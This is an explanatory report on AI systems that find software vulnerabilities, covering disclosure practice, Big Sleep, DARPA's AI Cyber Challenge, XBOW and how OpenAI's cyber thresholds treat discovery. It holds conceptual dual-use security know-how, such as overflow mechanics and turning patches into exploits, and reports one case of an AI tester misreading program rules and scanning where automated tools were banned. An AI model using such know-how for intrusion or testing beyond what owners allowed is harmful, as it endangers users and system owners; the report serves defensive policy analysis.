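# AI Vulnerability Discovery: Hazard Trigger or Software Defense

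## Software vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and hazard triggers

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI systems to find unreported security flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit, such as run a stranger's commands or reveal another user's data. Systems that look for these flaws include Google's Big Sleep, the programs that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge of DARPA (the US defense research agency), the commercial system XBOW and general-purpose language models. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects.

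Finding a flaw in a piece of software can help its maintainer, the person or company responsible for it, repair the flaw, but it can also help an intruder break in. AI developers and governments have begun to write rules that restrict a model once it becomes dangerously good at attacking computers, and they have to decide whether skill at finding flaws is enough to trigger those rules.

### One flaw, from suspicion to exploit

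Suppose a volunteer maintains a free library (a ready-made piece of code) for reading photographs, and phone makers and websites build it into their products. Each photo can carry a caption, and a number in the file gives the caption's length. The library reserves memory for 200 characters, reads the number, and copies that many characters into the reserved memory. The code never checks whether the number is greater than 200. Real captions are short, so the library works for years and nobody notices the missing check.

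Then someone reading the code sees that the comparison is missing. So far they only suspect a vulnerability, because another part of the library may reject long captions before they reach the copying step, making the omission harmless. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls findings at this stage "candidates", a term that covers every distinct crash or hypothesis Claude produced, before anyone sorted the real ones from the mistaken ones.

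To confirm the flaw, the finder makes a photo in which the caption number is far too large and opens it with the library. The library writes past the end of the reserved memory, overwrites whatever was stored next to it, and crashes. That photo is a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw. Vulnerability discovery consists of locating a flaw and giving reason to believe that it is real, but does not include using it to gain control.

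A crash can take a service offline, but it does not let an attacker take over the machine. To do that, the attacker has to control what gets overwritten, so that the program keeps running and does what the attacker wants, and has to get around the protections in modern operating systems. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access, control or data. Attackers often have to chain several vulnerabilities together to compromise a hardened target, which is a system with up-to-date software and working defenses.

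Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, long defended publishing demonstration code by arguing that, in almost all cases, an attacker would need to do substantial further research before using it in a real attack. The team last revised the page containing this argument in July 2025. By November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) was writing on the team's behalf in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models had made attackers faster at both finding and exploiting flaws. The older argument is still right that causing a crash and building an exploit are separate tasks, but its estimate of the work needed to get from one to the other is no longer reliable.

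Attackers and defenders do the same work until they have a proof of vulnerability, such as a photo that crashes the program, and the proof alone does not show which of them made it. The attacker then builds an exploit and keeps the flaw secret. It remains a zero-day until the maintainer knows of it and has fixed it. The defender instead reports the flaw to the maintainer, and can usually stop at the crash because the repair is the same whatever an attacker might have built. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Dutch, Japanese and British agencies, similarly advises software makers to limit outside researchers to the least exploitation that confirms a flaw.

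Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts observed exploitation of about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities published in the first eight months of 2026. This is a minimum, because some attacks go unseen and attackers may still exploit more of these vulnerabilities. Zero-days are harder for defenders to handle because there is no fix to install. Attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025.

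### Report, patch and installation

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainer of a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has arranged such exchanges since 1988, and its *CVD Guide* describes a process of gathering information from finders, sharing it with the people who need it, and then telling the public about the flaw and its remedy. In the photo library's case, the volunteer receives the crashing photo with an explanation, repeats the crash, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. CISA also advises maintainers to search for other examples of the same kind of mistake, which here could well include a failure to check the length of the photo's title.

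Finders and maintainers have argued for decades over how long the finder should stay silent. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes coordinated disclosure in the strict sense, where the two sides negotiate a date, from what many call "responsible" disclosure, where the finder sets the date and the maintainer adapts. Google Project Zero moved from negotiation to fixed dates after its researchers had spent more than ten years letting vendors choose. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came. Under a 90-day deadline, vendors shipped a fix in time for all but 95 of 2,131 flaws the team had reported by July 2025. The team chose which products to examine, and many came from large companies with paid security staff, so a lone volunteer maintainer might miss the deadline more often.

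The case for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed depends on the assumption that nobody else will find it first. Silvanovich argues that language models have weakened that assumption, because her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and other people, some of them malicious, have similar tools. Project Zero therefore announced in November 2026 that it would publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists, and would shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports vendors' objections that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's findings before worse ones reported by others. The team conceded that secrecy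 still has some short-term value, so it staged the change. Anthropic is moving sooner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, and from January 1, 2027, will give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws that it reports and 45 days to fix the rest.

A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. For the photo library, it might be a single line that rejects any caption number above 200. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was missing, so an attacker who had not found the vulnerability can start from the patch, which confirms that it exists. Developing an exploit this way used to take skill and time. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to turn published patches for the web framework React into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's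 *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. This is one case, and Anand is experienced. Project Zero nevertheless now plans as if there were no delay between a patch and a working exploit, which Silvanovich calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior."

A patch protects users only once they install it. The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known, or its fix being published, and users installing the fix. (Project Zero counts only from the release of the fix.) Fixes to a library face an additional delay, which Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, named the "upstream patch gap". For example, the library's maintainer may have published the fix, but the phone maker has not yet built it into the phone's software. The phone's owner then has nothing to install and can do very little, while an attacker can already read the patch. A well-meaning finder's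 discovery can therefore make some users less safe for a while, even when everybody has followed the rules. It makes them safer in the end if the update arrives, and sooner if an attacker already knew about the flaw.

### How people found flaws before language models

People looked for software vulnerabilities long before AI. In code review, a person reads the program and looks for mistakes such as the missing comparison. Good reviewers can understand what the code is for, so they can catch errors that don't cause a crash. But reviewers are slow, and large programs have millions of lines.

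Fuzzing tools look for flaws by feeding a program masses of malformed input and recording what makes it crash, rather than by reading the code. A fuzzer testing the photo library would alter ordinary photos at random, or with some guidance from which parts of the code each photo reaches, and would eventually produce one with an oversized caption number. The crash would prove the vulnerability exists without anyone having suspected it, but somebody would then have to work backward to find the cause. Fuzzing does poorly on flaws that leave the program running normally. For example, Anand reported an online shop that let anyone complete a purchase for zero dollars. A tool that watches only for crashes would miss this flaw.

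Penetration testers try to break into a live system as an attacker would, but with the owner's permission. They often write or run exploits, because the owner wants to know whether the defenses hold. They therefore share more steps with an attacker than the finder of the photo flaw does, and they differ from intruders mainly in having the owner's consent.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Hack the Pentagon, the US Defense Department's first, turned up nearly 140 distinct vulnerabilities in 2016, according to The Record. Bounties also roughly show how often people find the same flaw. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that its bounty program gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and it links the rise to AI. Some of that rise must come from growth in the total number of reports. Still, Anand learned that he was the eleventh person in six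 weeks to report the zero-dollar shop, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person who finds a flaw holds a secret.

Language models can read code, write the programs that drive a fuzzer, probe a live website and draft a bug bounty report. A rule about "finding vulnerabilities" therefore covers a good deal of ordinary security work.

### The two parts of a hazard trigger

A hazard trigger is a stated capability that obliges a developer or authority to add safeguards, limit access or stop work once a model has it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

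Karnofsky gives an example in which a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

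Withholding that advice does little harm because few people have a legitimate need for it. The form is awkward to apply to vulnerabilities because a great many programmers need to know where their software is broken.

A hazard trigger's condition can cover work that defenders need. A model might reliably spot missing length checks and produce the crashing photo but be unable to build an exploit. A discovery trigger, which fires on vulnerability discovery alone, would apply to this model, while a trigger conditioned on exploitation would not. The discovery trigger therefore covers work that attackers and defenders both do, and that the volunteer who maintains the photo library would want done. Someone who fears exploits could still choose it, treating discovery as the early sign. Karnofsky notes that testers can rarely run the decisive experiment, so they set tasks easier than the feared one,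 and that a commitment can leave a buffer by taking effect when a model comes near the dangerous capability.

Even when the condition is well chosen, the consequence can do damage. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter, speaking for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes thresholds that trigger information security requirements. A volunteer maintainer can keep using a model that the developer only has to guard against theft, but loses its help if the developer has to train it to refuse requests to look for flaws. Verified access gives a less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked, so it helps the volunteer only if they can pass the check. A halt takes the model away from everyone, but attackers who have another model keep using that one. These problems remain even if the condition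 is exploitation, since a model that can write exploits is probably also good at finding the flaws they need.

Should the condition of a hazard trigger be vulnerability discovery alone, without exploitation? If so, how would the consequence affect people who find and fix flaws before attackers use them?

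## How Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge systems and XBOW find vulnerabilities

A tool that reports vulnerabilities is of little use if most of its reports are wrong, because somebody has to check each one. Google's Big Sleep and the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge therefore crash a private copy of the software before they report a flaw in it. XBOW tests live websites with the owners' permission and confirms at least some flaws with a small, harmless attack. All of these systems became known in 2024 and 2025. Newer tools have since found many more flaws, but the older systems' builders explained their methods in unusual detail, and Google's current tools grew out of the older systems.

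### Project Naptime

Big Sleep began in mid-2023 as Project Naptime, a framework that lets a language model work roughly as a human security researcher does. Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google Project Zero built it and chose the name because they hoped to nap while it did their job.

Glazunov and Brand were reacting to tests of language models such as Meta's CyberSecEval 2, which gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defense. Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a guess, try it and correct it.

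Naptime gives the model four tools:

- A code browser shows the source of any function and every place where the program uses it.
- A Python interpreter does calculations and builds complicated inputs.
- A debugger runs the program on an input and can halt it at a chosen line to show the values in memory.
- A reporter lets the model declare success or give up.

When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashes, so false reports don't count. The researchers also compile the program with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. In the photo library described earlier, the 201st character of a caption might overwrite something unimportant and cause no visible problem, but AddressSanitizer would still stop the program there.

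Glazunov and Brand ran up to 20 separate attempts of at most 16 steps each, because having a model consider several ideas in one attempt turned out to be very inefficient. On tests where the model had to write past the end of reserved memory, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 out of 1 with Meta's prompt and 1.00 with Naptime. It had 20 tries in both cases, so the gain came from the tools and the room to reason.

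GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a harder set of memory tests, but the researchers noticed that many of the test programs had an accidental shortcut to a crash. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach by typing in an input, whereas in real software much of the work is deciding where to look. Glazunov and Brand said that substantial progress was still necessary before such tools would matter in their daily work.

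### The SQLite flaw of 2024

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, joined the project. The team decided where to look by starting from flaws that had already been fixed, an approach security researchers call variant analysis. Programmers often make the same mistake in several places, as attackers know, so a patch is a good hint about what else might be wrong.

Google Project Zero (2024) tried Big Sleep on SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. It then gave the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, each remaining change with the programmers' note explaining it, and asked for related problems that might still be in the code.

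In the run that succeeded, the agent summarized the change and proposed that SQLite might mishandle certain conditions in a database query. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test failed because it needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead, chose one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote a query with it. The query crashed SQLite, but because of a slightly different mistake from the one the agent had proposed. The agent explained the cause accurately only after the crash.

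SQLite stores the number of the column that a query refers to, and uses −1 as a special code for the row's ID. One function did not handle this code. It subtracted 1 from the column number to get a position in a list, which gave −2, and then tried to write to that position, before the start of the list. The copy of SQLite that the agent tested contained a check that halts the program at this point. Release builds omit the check, so the write corrupts an address that the program uses moments later. The team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this, but it did not need an exploit to report the flaw. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, in early October 2024, before the faulty code had appeared in an official release.

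Google announced the find in November 2024 and presented it as a flaw that fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing had missed it partly because one existing set-up did not include the number-series feature and another used an older version of the function without the mistake. The team then ran the AFL fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours with the feature switched on and still did not find the flaw. This comparison somewhat favors Big Sleep, because AFL works poorly on text formats such as database queries, where most random changes produce something SQLite rejects at once. Google Project Zero acknowledged this limitation and thought that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. Its account also describes one success without giving the number of failed runs.

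### CVE-2025-6965 and what Google declined to disclose

In July 2025 Google made a stronger claim about a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965 (a CVE number is a catalog number for a vulnerability). In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that only "threat actors" had known of the flaw and that it was at risk of exploitation. According to Walker, Google predicted the attack and cut it off by combining Big Sleep with intelligence about those attackers. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

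If this is right, the case is close to ideal for a defender. The attackers already knew about the flaw, so Big Sleep's discovery gave them nothing, and the repair took the flaw away from them. Google has said little about how Big Sleep found it, but Joyce (2025), writing in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as head of Google's threat intelligence group, said that a human would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find it. This suggests that Google knew roughly where the attackers were looking, and perhaps that Big Sleep compared an older version of SQLite with a newer one.

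SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused the outlet's request for technical details. The outlet could not establish what the intelligence analysts had told Big Sleep or how Google knew that an attack was coming. It also found no public reports of attackers exploiting SQLite flaws, and none in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, though that catalog is incomplete. This is weak evidence either way, because an attack that Google stopped in time would leave no such report. The flaw was real, since SQLite's developers fixed it in late June 2025, but Google is the only source for the claim that it stopped a planned attack. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* and other press coverage repeated the claim without adding independent evidence.

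### Big Sleep since August 2025

In August 2025 Google announced 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, which seems to be its latest total for this system alone. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the flaws were in open-source software, including a multimedia framework, printer filters and the Redis database. Google withheld the details because the maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws. Storyboard18's *Google's AI bug hunter reports 20 new security flaws* (2025) reported that Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and that a human expert took part in the final check before the reports went to maintainers.

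Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), from the team that secures the Chrome browser, describes Big Sleep as one part of a much larger operation. Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google security tool, run every 24 hours on all new changes to Chrome's code. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, about as many as in the whole batch published the previous summer.

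The same team built a separate agent system in early 2026 to search the rest of Chrome. It gives the models Chrome's full history of changes and past vulnerabilities, runs them over the code repeatedly because they find different things each time, and has a second agent criticize the results. One vulnerability it found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. It would have let an attacker who had taken over one of the browser's restricted processes read files on the user's computer.

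Chrome's versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the year's total at over 1,800 by late July. Big Sleep and Google's other agents should not get credit for all of these, because outsiders have AI tools too. By March 2026, Chrome had already received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, attributed the rise to AI models having become better at finding vulnerabilities. The pace continued in September, when Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed 230 security fixes for Chrome 153, including one for a critical flaw reported by an outside researcher, who earned $2,500.

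Fuzzing is still used in this work. Google finds it especially good at catching flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact or when someone combines seemingly unrelated operations.

### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave every competitor the same software, a fixed budget and a deadline, whereas Big Sleep's builders could choose their target and publish their successes. DARPA ran the challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, and asked teams to build cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

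Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the AI Cyber Challenge final from the competition's database and the code of all seven systems. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and others at Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest.

The final lasted about 143 hours, and teams could not touch their systems during it. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. The organizers built the challenges from real open-source programs, such as the file transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, and planted vulnerabilities in most of them. They wrote most of these vulnerabilities by hand, modeling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answer from its training data. For each scored challenge, they supplied at least one harness, a small program that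 feeds an input into the part of the software under test. The photo library's maintainer would have to write a harness before one of these systems could start work.

A system had 12 hours to search a whole program in some challenges and six hours to examine a recent change in others. It could submit a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a verdict on whether another tool's warning was correct, and a bundle linking the submissions that concerned the same flaw.

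A proof earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a verdict up to 1. The value fell steadily with time, to half at the deadline:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time))

A patch submitted three hours into a 12-hour challenge had nine hours remaining, so it earned 6 × (0.5 + 9/24), or 5.25 points. A bundle could add as many as 7 points, but one wrong link turned the reward into a penalty. The organizers reasoned that a bundle saves a maintainer time if it is correct and wastes it otherwise.

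The organizers also multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. This penalized occasional errors very little but discouraged teams from submitting many guesses. A system with 90 percent accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50 percent lost about 6 percent of its score and one with 40 percent lost about 13 percent.

The AI Cyber Challenge awarded no points for exploits. This was a deliberate change from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which programs wrote exploits against their opponents and patches to protect themselves. In the new contest, a patch was worth three times as much as a proof of a vulnerability. A system could get credit for a patch without finding a proof itself, because the organizers tested every patch against their own proofs and those that all the teams submitted.

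### What the seven systems found

In August 2025, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the systems together found 54 planted vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code and patched 43 of them. Patches took an average of 45 minutes.

Two sets of percentages are in circulation for these results. The systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities, which gave 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. The administrator later determined that there had been 63, so the current figures are 86 and 68 percent. DARPA's page describes the 68 percent as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified", but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched about 80 percent of the 54 they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 percent found and 25 percent patched.

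The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later used the full database and counted 25 in 10 projects, with patches for 12. Every team found at least one. These flaws are better evidence than the planted ones that the method works on ordinary software, although there are far fewer of them.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compares this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is hard to interpret because DARPA must be counting tasks as something smaller than one team's work on one challenge project. The final had 53 challenge projects, and Team Atlanta alone spent roughly $103,000, which was 87 percent of its computing budget and 59 percent of its language model credit. Even if the other six teams had spent nothing, the average would be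 about $279 per team and project. A maintainer who ran Team Atlanta's winning system on one program in the same way would probably pay closer to $2,000.

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that got the technology into real critical-infrastructure software.

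Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the security company AISLE, which claims that its AI system was the first to find all 12 zero-days in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE also claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received 2025 CVE numbers. These are the company's own claims, but OpenSSL is among the most closely examined programs in existence, so a find there is stronger evidence of an AI system's ability than one in neglected code. Anthropic had made far more reports, 5,087 by November 2026.

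### Team Atlanta's system and why it won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the AI Cyber Challenge with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, came second with 219.4, and the US and South Korean team Theori came third with 210.7.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, runs many methods at once and shares results among them. One group of modules improves ordinary fuzzing. For the photo library, a language model would read the harness, work out what a photo file looks like, and write a short Python script that produces photos for the fuzzer to alter. If the fuzzer got stuck at a check in the code, the model would write an input that satisfied it. Another module works backward mathematically from a condition in the code to an input that meets it.

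A second group of systems starts from the code. Language models and conventional analysis tools list suspicious places, and the system discards those that no input can reach. An agent then tries to write an input that reaches the suspicious line and triggers the flaw. If the input fails, the system still passes it to the fuzzer, since a photo with a slightly wrong caption number may need only a small random change to cause the crash.

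Once Atlantis has a proof of a flaw, eight patching agents with different designs can work on the repair, and the system stops when one produces a valid patch. It checks drafts against a single proof to save time, then tests the patch against more proofs before submitting it. A language model also judges whether the patch fixes the cause of the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues credit Atlantis's win mainly to the system's having kept running, rather than to this variety. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Another system generated over 1,200 proofs for a single vulnerability, then ran out of resources and crashed. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found many flaws but scored only 14.2 points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Atlantis also failed in places and was unavailable for every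 Java challenge based on one program, Apache POI. The account's emphasis on reliability is easier to believe because some of its authors are from the winner's university and had an obvious reason to praise the winner's ideas instead.

Theori had more points than second-placed Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 for inaccurate submissions and finished third, 8.7 points behind. Theori also had the best score for proofs in the Java challenges, most of which came early, while nearly all the systems were still running. Its third place is therefore a poor measure of how well its system finds flaws.

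To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on them under laboratory conditions. Without a language model, it found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They estimated that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have placed among the top three. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Fifteen of these were in recent code changes, where a model could read the altered lines and reason about what they had broken. Others required input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet, that random changes would almost always corrupt.

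Some of the planted flaws were not found by any system. Triggering two of them in curl required encryption or a chain of exact calculations, and the language models made mistakes in those steps. In a PDF library, one easily triggered flaw kept stopping the program before any system could reach two deeper ones.

Patching was less dependable than the count of 43 suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave known proofs to two simpler patching agents and had people review every patch that passed the automatic tests. Reviewers rejected 20 of 53 such patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and 26 of 57 from the other agent. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake in place. One patch to an image library produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The competitors' own systems mostly did better, but Zhang and colleagues found incorrect patches from them too. A program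 can easily detect a crash, but no equally simple test shows that a repair is right, so a maintainer still has to read it.

### XBOW on live websites

XBOW automates penetration testing. Its developers first gave it practice exercises and then the source code of open-source web applications. Customers and other researchers wanted to know whether it could find vulnerabilities without source code, so in 2025 the company entered it in bug bounty programs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs for many organizations.

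XBOW began by choosing targets, as its *The Road to Top 1* explains. HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets, each with rules limiting what testers may touch. A language model read the rules with some help from people, but sometimes misread them. One program expelled XBOW because its rules prohibited automatic scanners. XBOW's software then looked up more web addresses belonging to each organization and scored them on features such as login forms, visible defenses and the number of pages that accept input. It also compared page contents and screenshots to avoid testing near-identical copies of the same site.

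XBOW then probed the promising sites. A website rarely crashes when it has a flaw, so XBOW cannot rely on crashes to confirm its findings, as Big Sleep does. The company instead built "validators" to confirm each type of finding. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks that XBOW's code runs. This check does not rely on a language model's judgment, but the company says some validators do use a language model, so not every XBOW finding has the mechanical confirmation that a crash provides.

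People at XBOW reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires. The company describes the findings themselves as fully automated. It submitted nearly 1,060 of them, with these outcomes at the time of its account:

| Outcome on HackerOne | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged: acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
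| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

XBOW's own figures contradict its claim that program owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue. Owners had resolved or acknowledged 433 reports, about 41 percent of those in the table. Another 20 percent were duplicates, which usually means that the flaw was real but someone else had reported it first. The "informative" reports are harder to judge. XBOW says that many concerned flaws in other companies' software or types of flaw that the program had excluded, so these could still be genuine vulnerabilities. XBOW's security team withdrew most of the 36 reports that did not apply.

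These results took XBOW to first place on HackerOne's US ranking and then, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), to first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. Waisman, who works for the company, concluded that an AI can perform "at the highest level of security research." The sites were real, and the programs' owners, who had no reason to favor XBOW, judged the findings. But the ranking supports a narrower conclusion than Waisman's, because a system that can scan thousands of sites at once can gain a great deal from volume, and the company selected sites for the best return and concentrated on particular types of flaw. About two-thirds of the recent findings that owners had rated were of medium or low severity, though 54 were critical. The ranking also doesn't show how many flaws XBOW missed on the sites it tested, or how much it spent.

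Waisman calls the targets hardened, and some surely were. XBOW found an unknown vulnerability in GlobalProtect, the security company Palo Alto Networks' product for remote access to an employer's network, and the flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. But XBOW's earlier account includes systems up to 30 years old, and a success against one of those does not show that XBOW could break into a well-defended network.

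In August 2025, XBOW stopped competing for rank on HackerOne and turned to testing its customers' software before release, when flaws cannot yet harm users. It continued to use HackerOne to try out experimental abilities.

### How much of an attack confirmation requires

The Chrome team's agents do the least of these systems when searching for flaws. They only read source code, on locked-down machines without general internet access. If a report includes a demonstration, an automated process later runs it on the affected versions of the browser to confirm the flaw. A model that is good at reading code could therefore give Google useful leads without attacking anything, as long as another program or a person confirmed them.

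Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge systems also build an input that makes the software fail. They test it on their own copy, so no outside computer is at risk, and they stop at the crash without developing an exploit. The terms builders use can hide the difference between a crash and an exploit. Zhang and colleagues write of "exploit" agents that only have to trigger a crash, and in Meta's suite, models were asked to "exploit" a toy program by making it print an impossible score. A rule based on such labels could treat a crash as a break-in.

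XBOW goes further because of the flaws it looks for. When its code runs in the automated browser, XBOW has used the vulnerability to do what an attacker would want to do, which meets the definition of an exploit even though XBOW controls the browser. A test for cross-site scripting that stopped short of this would show the site's owner only that a vulnerability might exist. A trigger conditioned on exploitation would therefore not apply to Big Sleep's work on SQLite but could apply to an ordinary test of a website, even one that the owner had requested.

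## What safety frameworks and laws say about finding vulnerabilities

OpenAI sets two thresholds for a model's skill at attacking computers, High and Critical. Critical requires working exploits or complete attacks, so finding vulnerabilities is not enough. It is unclear whether finding them is enough for High, because OpenAI names discovery together with exploitation but leaves its list of qualifying abilities open. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time, and released it two days later with limits on its use for security work.

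### OpenAI's thresholds

Both levels come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In December 2025, the company restated the High level in different words in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in place since May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

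| Rule | Condition | Consequence | Is discovery alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, April 2025 | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Safeguards against misuse before outside release, safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use, and stronger security controls | Ambiguous |
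| High, as restated in December 2025 | The model can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | Refusal training, monitoring and tiered access for defenders | Probably not |
| Critical, April 2025 | With tools and no human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, or can invent and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when told only the goal | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | No |
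| Cyber offense risk, May 2026 | The model risks enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example through "automated vulnerability discovery" | Assess and reduce the risk, and do not deploy the model if too much remains | It counts toward the risk but restricts nothing by itself |

A High classification has not stopped OpenAI from releasing models. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By July, it was treating all three models in a new family as High, including the cheapest, and it released them with safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A programmer who uses one of these models to look for missing length checks is therefore already using a model above a hazard trigger, and needs to know which requests the safeguards block.

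### Whether High covers discovery alone

On an ordinary reading, a model automates "the discovery and exploitation" of vulnerabilities only if it does both, so a model that could make the photo that crashes the photo library but couldn't write an exploit would not qualify.

The words "including by" complicate this reading. A model meets the condition for High if it removes a bottleneck, and the two kinds of automation are examples of how it might do so. A model that only finds flaws could qualify if a shortage of unknown flaws is holding attackers back. This would be true of a skilled group that can write exploits but has run out of flaws to use them on. A group that can't write exploits would gain much less from a set of files that crash a program. Whether discovery alone counts as High therefore depends on what limits attackers, and OpenAI's threshold gives no test for deciding that. It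 also doesn't explain when a vulnerability is "operationally relevant", although the phrase presumably excludes flaws of no use in a real attack.

OpenAI's thresholds apply only to its own models. If the discovery-and-exploitation example were applied to the systems described earlier, it would exclude Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge systems, which stop at a crash, and would arguably cover XBOW. Whether the example covers a system is a weak guide to how much that system would help an attacker compared with the others.

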